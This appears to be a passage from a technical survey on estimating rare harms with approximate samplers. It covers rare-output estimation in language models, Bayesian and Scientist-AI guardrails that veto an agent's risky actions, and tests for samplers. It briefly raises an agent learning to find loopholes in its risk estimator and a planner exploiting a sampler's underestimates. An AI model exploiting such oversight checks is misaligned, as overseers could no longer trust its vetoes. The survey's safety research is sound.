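Hashing shifts the difficulty of sampling to the solver, which often handles practical problems well. But in the Ising models built from digital signatures, a single solver call could amount to forging a signature. The solver also has to work with the energy as a formula, so hashing suits hand-written rules over discrete outcomes far better than a large neural network over continuous ones.

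### Rare outputs of language models

Very small probabilities are hard to estimate even with a perfect sampler. Researchers can sample text freely from a language model, but they still struggle to measure its worst behaviour because it is so rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formalised this problem as low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often inputs from a given distribution will make a model's output have some property, when that is too rare to observe by sampling.

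The experiments used small transformers with one, two or four layers to test estimates of how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion runs per input distribution, and the tests included only tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which such a token would almost never appear as the top choice.

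Two of their methods use importance sampling, drawing more often from inputs likely to produce the target token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, works without finding an input that triggers the token. It records the model's final internal activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, giving n² artificial samples.

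Importance sampling gave the best results, but it can only work if it finds inputs that trigger the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. Such an estimate relies on an assumption about the model's structure rather than a search, so it can be too low if the assumption is wrong.

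### Multilevel splitting

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to the same benchmark. This method estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For a crash, the levels could be the smallest gap between the van and another vehicle. Suppose one journey in ten has a gap under 2 metres, one in ten of those has a gap under 1 metre, and there are four more levels with the same one in ten chance, the last being a collision. The crash probability is then 0.1^6, or one in a million.

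The algorithm starts with, say, 1,000 journeys and sets the first level so that the 100 closest to a collision pass. It discards the rest, copies the 100 until there are 1,000 again, and moves each copy with a random walk that rejects any step back above the level. Then it sets the next level. Six rounds reach the collisions, whereas plain sampling would need 100 million journeys to produce about 100 of them. With a score-only model, the walks need only weights, but the starting journeys must be good samples and the walks must mix at every level. If the worst crashes don't begin as near misses, selecting for near misses moves the walks away from them.

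Parulekar and Liu ran the walks on the model's internal activations, using the target token's margin over its best rival to set the levels. They compared the results under losses that penalise underestimates to different degrees. For a true probability q and an estimate p, their loss is proportional to

$$\int_q^p (t-q)(t+\epsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

where the small constant ϵ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Ignoring ϵ and scaling for the size of q, a tenfold error in either direction costs 2.96 at α = 1.5. At α = 2, a tenfold underestimate costs 6.70 and a tenfold overestimate only 1.40.

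With nearly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition had the lowest loss because it tends to overestimate. A firm that wants a warning before any dangerous trip might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition even though it is less accurate, but might not if its staff have started to ignore false alarms.

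The importance-sampling methods did badly in these comparisons, often returning zero for the rarest tokens. They had outperformed the other methods in 2024, probably because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros. A planner can't make that adjustment, because the true probability is what it is trying to estimate.

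Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. The walks sample from a bell-like distribution fitted to the activations, and some of the worst underestimates came from a poor fit in its tails. Some activations that the walks reach may not correspond to any real text. The reference answers are also noisy, since a token with probability 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. All the tests used small models and inputs of independent random tokens.

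In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's random choices lead to a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces such answers more often, then reweight the results to match the original. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could measure probabilities near 10^−4 with 500 samples. At that probability, 95 percent of plain sampling runs of the same size would contain no harmful answers. They also found that harmless rewording of a prompt could change the probability by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one situation may not carry over to a similar one.

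The reweighting uses the exact probability of each answer under both models. With a score-only model, a planner can estimate W_H in the same way by sampling from a proposal that favours crashes, but it needs a separate estimate of Z.

### Bounding harm over plausible theories

All these methods estimate risk using a single model, which may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from a posterior over many theories and look for a bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which one it is.

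Suppose a courier firm gives a 10 percent probability to the theory that its bridge ices over. Crossing has a 30 percent chance of a crash if the theory is true and a 0.1 percent chance if it is false. The average risk is 3.1 percent, so a check with a 5 percent limit would let the van cross, even though the risk is about ten times the average if the bridge does ice over.

Bengio and colleagues instead search for a cautious but plausible theory, the one that maximises posterior probability times probability of harm. Here the products are 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, so the cautious theory is the icy one and the estimated risk is 30 percent. They prove that with enough independent observations, the risk under this theory is at least the true risk. The proof is short. Let p(τ) be a theory's posterior and h(τ) its probability of harm, with τ* the true theory and τ̃ the cautious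 one. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, and then

$$p(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ p(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ p(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

Dividing by p(τ*) gives the bound. The search compares products, so the posterior's normaliser cancels and prior times likelihood is enough. This makes the rule attractive for a score-only posterior, as long as the planner can compute the risk under each theory. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. It also requires a countable set of distinct theories that includes the true one with positive prior probability, and observations that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent that chooses its own actions violates the last condition, because its observations depend on what it has learned.

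Another theorem drops the independence condition. Theories are ranked by posterior, and each is kept if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the kept theories is at least the true risk at every point in time. This holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average as data arrive, so the posterior has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its starting value.

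For the bridge, with δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.2, α must be below 0.01. The icy theory stays in the set until its posterior falls below about 1 percent, and the van can't cross until then. But if there were 2^100 theories with equal priors, α would have to be below 4 × 10^−32. The set would then include nearly every theory that the data hadn't decisively refuted, and probably one that predicts disaster for any action.

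### Deaths and reward in a bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated bandit with ten arms. An arm's average reward depends on ten known yes-or-no features and ten unknown yes-or-no weights, so there are 1,024 theories, one for each possible setting of the weights. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so arms with higher average rewards are more dangerous. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk exceeds a limit.

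A guardrail given the true theory prevented nearly all deaths when the limit on risk per step was low. At a limit of 10 percent, deaths were common even with this ideal guardrail, because a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93 percent chance of an explosion. A guardrail that averaged the risk over the posterior also prevented deaths at low limits, but it allowed many at higher limits, and the agent generally earned less reward than with the ideal guardrail.

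The results for the cautious set depended heavily on α. Values near 0 blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. Values near 1 left only the most probable theories in the set and allowed frequent deaths. Intermediate values performed much like the posterior average. The rule based on the single cautious theory was about as strict as a low α, although the bandit violates the rule's assumptions.

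With 1,024 equally probable theories, the guarantee at 95 percent confidence requires α below 0.00005. In practice, when α was large, the set's highest risk exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

### What approximation takes away

The bandit example has few enough theories that the planner can compute the posterior exactly. With more theories, it would have to use random walks or a trained sampler, and the bound would hold only if the true theory remained among those it considered. If a sampler drops the theory that the bridge is icy, the estimated risk of crossing falls from 30 percent to 0.1 percent, even though the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the exact posterior is only 0.1.

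Relative accuracy would be enough to preserve the guarantee. If the approximation kept every theory's posterior within a factor of ten of its true value, the planner could make α ten times smaller and the theorem would still apply. A bound on total variation can't replace this condition unless it is smaller than the posterior that the true theory might have. Bengio and colleagues point out that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior, because it requires the total probability of all the theories ranked above each one.

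The search for the most dangerous plausible theory can also make the risk estimate too low. If the search stops before finding that theory, it returns one that assigns the plan less risk, so the result is only a lower bound on the intended upper bound. Bengio and colleagues list efficient search and approximation error among their open problems, as well as the possibility that an agent will learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. They suggest using trained samplers for the search, but these can miss the most dangerous theories.

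### LawZero's predictor

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is developing a related design called Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Scientist AI serves as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. The guardrail can also reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable, because calculating a conditional probability involves dividing by the premise's probability, and the result becomes unreliable as that probability approaches zero. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends this kind of check before consequential actions, alongside safeguards elsewhere in the system.

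*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal case for the design. A network learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements written in ordinary language. The guardrail then compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains, and withholds the action when the difference is too large. For example, a difference of 1 would mean a rise in risk from 1 percent to 2.7 percent. Like the averaging guardrail in the bandit, this guardrail uses the posterior's overall probability of harm rather than the probability under the most dangerous plausible theory.

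Bengio and colleagues (2026) consider which approximation errors would be dangerous. To cause a serious harm that would be unlikely to happen by chance, the predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it does not directly favour such a pattern. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are.

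The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and it measures safety against the posterior instead of the true world. A predictor that matched its posterior perfectly would still assign the bridge a 3.1 percent risk. Important parts of the design are also unbuilt, including the program that would turn raw text into suitable training statements.

For difficult questions, the predictor can average over intermediate statements that a trained network proposes, such as "the bridge was icy this morning". If that network never proposes the statement that would reveal a danger, the average can leave the danger out.

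## Testing whether the approximation kept the behaviour that matters

A risk estimate that leaves out a danger looks like any other low estimate, so developers need to test a sampler before a planner relies on it. Even a sampler with a small overall error can miss rare dangers. If its distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.005 from the target, a crash risk of 10 percent comes out between 9.5 and 10.5 percent, which would change few decisions. But a risk of 0.01 percent could come out as zero, and a route with an estimated risk of 0.01 percent could have a true risk of 0.51 percent.

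The same error can change how actions are ranked. If an on-time delivery is worth 1 and a crash is worth −100, moving 0.005 of probability between them changes a route's average value by about 0.5.

Objectives that reward staying close to a reference model have a similar weakness. One common objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a sampler's shortfall on this objective is exactly β times its reverse KL divergence from the ideal distribution. If the ideal distribution gives a crash on route A a probability of 0.01, a sampler that leaves out the crash but is otherwise accurate has a shortfall of only about 0.01β.

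### Measurements and thresholds

Each protected quantity therefore needs its own measurement. The thresholds below are examples for the courier firm, since no standard sets them.

| Protected quantity | Measurement | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | Share of test cases where the sampler leads to a worse choice than exact answers do | At most 1%, ignoring trivial losses |
| Probability of harm | Estimated risk divided by exact risk | Never below one half |
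| Presence of rare outcomes | Number of draws that land on a planted harm of known probability | Within the range that exact draws give 99% of the time |
| Closeness to reference behaviour | Largest factor by which the planner raises an action's probability above the human couriers' | No more than the safety argument assumes |
| Frequency of vetoes | Share of dangerous plans the check passes, and share of safe plans it blocks | No dangerous plan passed in 300; at most 5% of safe plans blocked |

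The firm's risk limits should determine the thresholds. If the estimated risk is always at least half the true risk, a firm with a 2 percent limit can accept routes with estimates under 1 percent. If the check rejects all 300 dangerous plans in a test, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the check misses fewer than 1 percent of such plans.

Measuring a risk p to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100/p independent draws, which is 10,000 for a risk of 1 percent and a million for 0.01 percent. When a firm compares several estimators, it can also give rarer harms more weight. In Parulekar and Liu's loss, the setting γ makes an event that is ten times rarer count 10^γ times as much.

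### Exact answers on small instances

Testing starts with a model small enough to solve exactly. With 20 streets there are about a million possible mornings, so a computer can add up all their weights and calculate the exact risk, the best action and the correct veto for each test case.

A small model can be too easy a test, however. In the Ising model with interaction strength β = 1.6 and 100 streets, the most likely number of blocked streets is about 10 million times as probable as the halfway point that a walk must cross. With 20 streets, the ratio is only about 50, so a walk that would never cross between modes in the real model easily passes the test. Raising β to about 2.8 in the small model restores the original ratio.

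Larger models can also have exact answers if the developer builds them from simple parts. Xu adds up one-dimensional energies, which makes Z a product of one-dimensional integrals. Xu then rotates and stretches the coordinates, which hides the simple structure from the sampler but changes log Z by a known amount. To estimate how much probability a trained sampler had missed, Xu used a carefully tuned sequential Monte Carlo method. The method's average error rose from 0.008 before the coordinate change to 0.111 after it.

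Computer scientists have also developed testers that estimate a sampler's total variation distance from a known distribution. Many of them, including those in *On Testing of Samplers* (2020), use conditional draws, meaning draws restricted to a chosen subset of the outcomes. The tester in *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) needs on the order of n²/ζ⁴ such draws to estimate the distance to within ζ for n yes-or-no variables. For 100 streets, ignoring constants, that is 1.6 billion draws for an accuracy of 0.05 and 1.6 × 10^21 for 0.00005. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (2025) extends this kind of test to outcomes that are whole numbers with no upper limit. These testers can catch large errors, but checking a small risk takes far fewer draws if harmful outcomes are counted directly.

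### Planting rare harms

The next test adds an artificial accident to the model. If w(x) is the original weight and b(x) is a simple distribution concentrated on the artificial accident, the new weight is

$$w'(x) = w(x) + W\,b(x),$$

and the normaliser rises from Z to exactly Z + W. On route B, where Z = 200, an accident with W = 2 has a probability of 2/202, or about 1 percent. In 1,000 exact draws it would appear about ten times, and between 3 and 19 times in 99 percent of such tests. A sampler that never produces it fails.

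The normalizing constant Z is unknown in the full model, but a developer can alter the energy to plant two accidents with weights of 10 and 1, then check whether the sampler visits them in that ratio. A learned sampler has to train on the altered energy, because otherwise it cannot learn about the accidents.

Planted accidents must be as hard to reach as real ones. Xu proves that if a single random start leads to a mode with probability α, a search with R starts misses it with probability (1 − α)^R, regardless of the mode's weight. A search with 1,000 starts almost never misses a mode with α = 0.01, but it misses one with α = 0.0001 about 90 percent of the time. Developers should therefore plant accidents of several widths and at several distances from ordinary journeys. Even if the sampler finds them all, it may have missed real accidents.

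### Walks from inside and outside

Developers can test whether a walk has mixed by starting some walks at ordinary journeys and others at crashes, then comparing the crash rates. The crashes can be recorded or planted, because the test doesn't require exact samples.

The most widely used comparison is R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. For long walks, it is close to

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{within}}}},$$

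where V_within is the average variance within a walk and V_between is the variance of the walks' averages. A value near 1 means that the walks agree. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four walks from diverse starting points, replacing values by their ranks, and accepting the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01. They also ask for an effective sample size above 400. The older limit for R-hat was 1.1, and they found that R-hat could fall below it well before the walks had converged.

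R-hat can still miss disagreement about rare harms. Suppose two walks on route B start outside the crash region and give a crash rate of 5 percent, while two start inside and give 15 percent. R-hat for the crash rate is about 1.02, which passes the old limit and fails the new one. On route A, rates of 0.5 and 1.5 percent give an R-hat of 1.002, which passes both limits, although the rates again differ by a factor of three. Comparing the crash counts would reveal the problem. With 2,000 nearly independent draws from each pair of walks, the counts would be about 10 and 30, a difference of more than three standard errors.

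The threshold of 400 is also too low for rare harms. It corresponds to about four crashes on route A, so the standard error of the estimated risk would be half the risk itself. Vehtari and colleagues warn that convergence in the centre of a distribution is weak evidence that estimates of rare events are reliable, and they provide separate effective sample sizes for the tails.

*The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient diagnostic can always tell a walk that is close to its target from one that is still far away. This holds even if the diagnostic is given the starting point and a correct upper limit on the mixing time.

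When data can be simulated, *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) provides a stronger, two-sided test. It uses bidirectional Monte Carlo to compute an upper bound, which holds on average, on the sum of the KL divergences between the sampler and the posterior in both directions. The sum has to be very small to protect against rare harm, because it is only 0.069 nats for a sampler that produces crashes on route A a thousand times too rarely.

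### What kernel Stein tests can and cannot detect

Kernel Stein tests check samples directly against an energy. They use only the gradient of the log-density, so they don't need Z. For any suitable smooth function f, samples from the target p satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(x)\cdot f(x) + \nabla\cdot f(x)\right] = 0.$$

For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, choosing f(x) = x turns the expression into 1 − x², which averages zero if the samples have the right variance. The uncorrected Langevin walk with step size λ = 1 produces a variance of 1.33, so the average is −0.33, an error that would be obvious with a thousand independent samples. The kernel version searches a large family of functions for the one with the largest average.

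Like score matching, Stein tests are barely sensitive to each mode's share of the probability. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, calculated the Fisher divergence for a sampler that reproduced one of two distant modes and missed the other. It was 0.0000016 even when the missing mode held 99.9 percent of the probability. The Stein statistic is also close to zero in this case, because the Fisher divergence limits how large it can be. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that matching higher derivatives doesn't solve the problem.

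Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, measured the effect by giving the test 1,000 samples from only one mode of a target with two equal modes. Once the modes were about six standard deviations apart, the test rejected the samples about 5 percent of the time, as often as it would reject samples drawn from the full target.

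Their remedy is to move the samples before testing them, using a random walk that can jump between modes. Because the walk leaves the target distribution unchanged, correct samples still pass, and wrong proportions between modes become easier to detect. With this change, the test rejected the one-mode samples almost every time. But the jumps depend on a search for the modes, so the test can still miss a crash mode that the search didn't find.

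### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration can test a sampler for a Bayesian posterior even when the correct posterior is unknown. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure.

1. Draw a theory from the prior.
2. Simulate data under that theory.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data to get L theories.
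4. Choose a number that describes each theory, such as its predicted delay, and count how many of the L theories have a lower value than the original one.
5. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

With an exact sampler, every count from 0 to L is equally likely, because the original theory is itself a draw from the posterior given the simulated data. The counts cluster at both ends if the sampler's distributions are too narrow, and in the middle if they are too wide. A rise or fall in frequency from 0 to L indicates bias.

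The original version of the test can pass a sampler that ignores the data. Suppose the theory that the bridge ices over has a prior probability of 20 percent, and the courier firm's sampler returns that theory 20 percent of the time whatever the data. The theory is also true in 20 percent of simulated weeks, so the counts look right.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by also comparing quantities that depend on the data, especially the data's likelihood under each theory. In the bridge example, the true theory gives the observed week a higher probability than its rival in 82 percent of simulations. For theories drawn from the prior, the figure is 74 percent. A thousand simulated weeks are enough to reveal the difference. Modrák and colleagues also break ties at random so the test works for yes-or-no quantities,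 such as whether the bridge ices over.

The starting point can invalidate this test too. If a walk starts at the theory that generated the data and never moves, all its draws tie with the original. Breaking those ties at random makes every count equally likely, so the walk passes the test.

The calibration test also averages over the prior. A theory with a prior probability of 0.001 appears in about one of 1,000 simulated weeks, so a sampler that drops it will usually pass. Developers can raise the theory's prior for the test, but this changes the posterior and may make the theory easier to find. Talts and colleagues stress that the test checks only the computation, not whether the model is right. The test also requires a program that simulates both theories and data, which a learned energy over outcomes does not provide.

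### Repeating the tests with more computation

If a planner's choices or vetoes change when the sampler gets four times as much computation, the original amount was too small. Xu applies this idea to the search for missing modes, counting the search as stable if quadrupling the number of starts adds less than 10 percent to both the number of modes and their total weight, and if few of the modes depend on a single start. Of 60 test runs, 16 met these conditions, and 15 of those estimated the missing probability to within 0.01.

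An answer can be wrong even if more computation doesn't change it. In one of Xu's runs, the smaller and larger searches found the same four of eight modes, so the total weight didn't change, but the estimate was off by 0.29. The added computation should therefore include new starting points and a different method, such as parallel tempering.

Small amounts of missing probability are harder to detect. When nothing was missing, Xu's check gave 0.098 with 256 starts and 0.006 with 1,024. With 256 starts, the check would be far too noisy to show whether a sampler had dropped the 1 percent of crashes on route A.

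### Testing again after the planner has optimised

A sampler can pass tests on ordinary plans but fail on the ones a planner chooses, because the planner looks for the lowest estimated risk and so tends to pick the few routes where the sampler misses crashes.

Even an exact sampler can make the chosen plan look safer than it is when it uses few draws. Suppose 1,000 routes all have a 10 percent crash risk. If the planner estimates each route's risk from 100 draws and picks the route with the lowest estimate, that estimate will usually be about 2 percent, and the route will pass a check with a 5 percent limit. A fresh set of 1,000 draws for that route would give about 10 percent. The final check should therefore use draws that were not used to choose the plan.

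New draws from the same sampler don't reveal a mode that it misses. To find one, the developer has to repeat the planted-accident and inside-start tests on the chosen plans and compare the estimated risks with those from another method.

### Three samplers on route B

Suppose the firm tests three samplers on the full model of route B, where crashes form a separate mode. The first is a well-mixed walk, and the second is a walk that starts at ordinary journeys and can't reach the crashes. The third is a learned sampler that produces no crashes but gives the probability of each draw. The table is derived from these assumptions, not from an experiment.

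| Check | Well-mixed walk | Stuck walk | Learned sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated crash risk (exact: 10%) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| R-hat for delay, ordinary starts only | Pass | Pass | Does not apply |
| Effective sample size from importance weights | Does not apply | Does not apply | Pass |
| Kernel Stein test | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Exact answers on a small model with the same barrier | Pass | Fail | Fail, if it drops crashes there too |
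| Planted accident behind a similar barrier | Pass | Fail | Fail, if it drops this mode too |
| Starts inside the crash region | Pass | Fail | Does not apply |
| Calibration on the bridge theories, if the sampler drops the icy one | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Four times as much of the same computation | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chosen plan checked by a method that finds crashes | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The learned sampler has no starting point, but the firm can use it to compute the probability of a recorded crash. On-time and late deliveries both have an importance weight of 180. If the sampler gives crashes a probability of 0.00001, their importance weight is 2 million instead, which immediately reveals the error. In *Beyond ELBOs*, Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend measures that average over samples from the target, but only five of their 12 kinds of benchmark target come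 with such samples.

Both faulty samplers rank the routes correctly when an on-time delivery is worth 1, a late one 0 and a crash −100. Leaving out crashes changes the averages for A and B from −0.1 and −9.4 to 0.91 and 0.67, so A still ranks first. But adding a bonus of 0.3 for taking B raises its average without crashes to 0.97, which puts B first even though A is still better when crashes are counted. The order test should therefore use a range of rewards.

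Neither faulty sampler ever triggers the 5 percent veto on B. If the human couriers used as the reference take B on 2 percent of journeys, a planner that always takes B does so 50 times as often as they do.

### What each remedy keeps

The table below compares the main remedies by what their guarantees and tests support. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from those results rather than proved or measured directly. A dash means the remedy doesn't address that quantity.

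| Remedy | Order of actions | Probability of harm | Rare outcomes | Closeness to reference | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the lowest energy | Lost when outcomes depend on chance | Lost | Lost | Lost* | Lost* |
| Rejection sampling with a valid constant | Kept with enough draws* | Kept with enough draws | Kept with enough draws | Kept if the target includes the reference* | Kept with enough draws* |
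| Random walk with an acceptance rule | Kept if mixed* | Kept if the remaining error is far below the risk | Kept if it crosses between modes | Kept if mixed and the target includes the reference* | Kept if mixed* |
| Backtracking walk (VGB) | Kept if all grades are accurate to within a constant factor* | Kept on the same condition, if run long enough | Kept on the same condition, if run long enough | Kept on the same condition* | Kept on the same condition* |
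| Sampler trained on reverse KL divergence | Kept in the long run with forced exploration | Lost if it drops a harmful mode | Often lost | Kept if the divergence is small and the target includes the reference* | Lost if it drops a harmful mode* |
| Quantilizer with exact trusted draws | Lost by design | Kept within a factor of 1/q | – | Kept within a factor of 1/q | – |
| Hashing with a completed solver run | Kept if the gaps exceed the error* | Kept within the stated factor | Kept in the total | – | Kept if the risk is far enough from the limit* |

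The entries for the backtracking walk use the stronger theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues. If the grades are accurate only on average, some rare outcomes can disappear even though the guarantee holds. The entry on forced exploration uses a theorem by Phan and colleagues about repeated choices among fixed actions. Under that theorem, the share of bad choices eventually shrinks, but any particular choice may still be bad.

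The evidence that trained samplers lose rare outcomes comes from experiments on artificial targets. Xu's results are one example, and Feng and colleagues also report trained samplers that covered only about half of the target despite effective sample sizes above 97 percent. Those experiments measured whether samplers missed modes of the target, and the modes did not represent accidents.

The entries on vetoes are all inferences. No published test appears to measure how often an approximate sampler changes the decisions of a safety check on a score-only world model. There also appear to be no published tests that measure how close such a planner stays to reference behaviour, or that retest a sampler after a planner has optimised against it. In the bandit experiments of Bengio and colleagues, the guardrails blocked actions, but the posterior was exact. Repeating those experiments with a random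 walk or a trained sampler in place of the exact posterior would measure the change in vetoes directly, because the true risk of every action in them is known.
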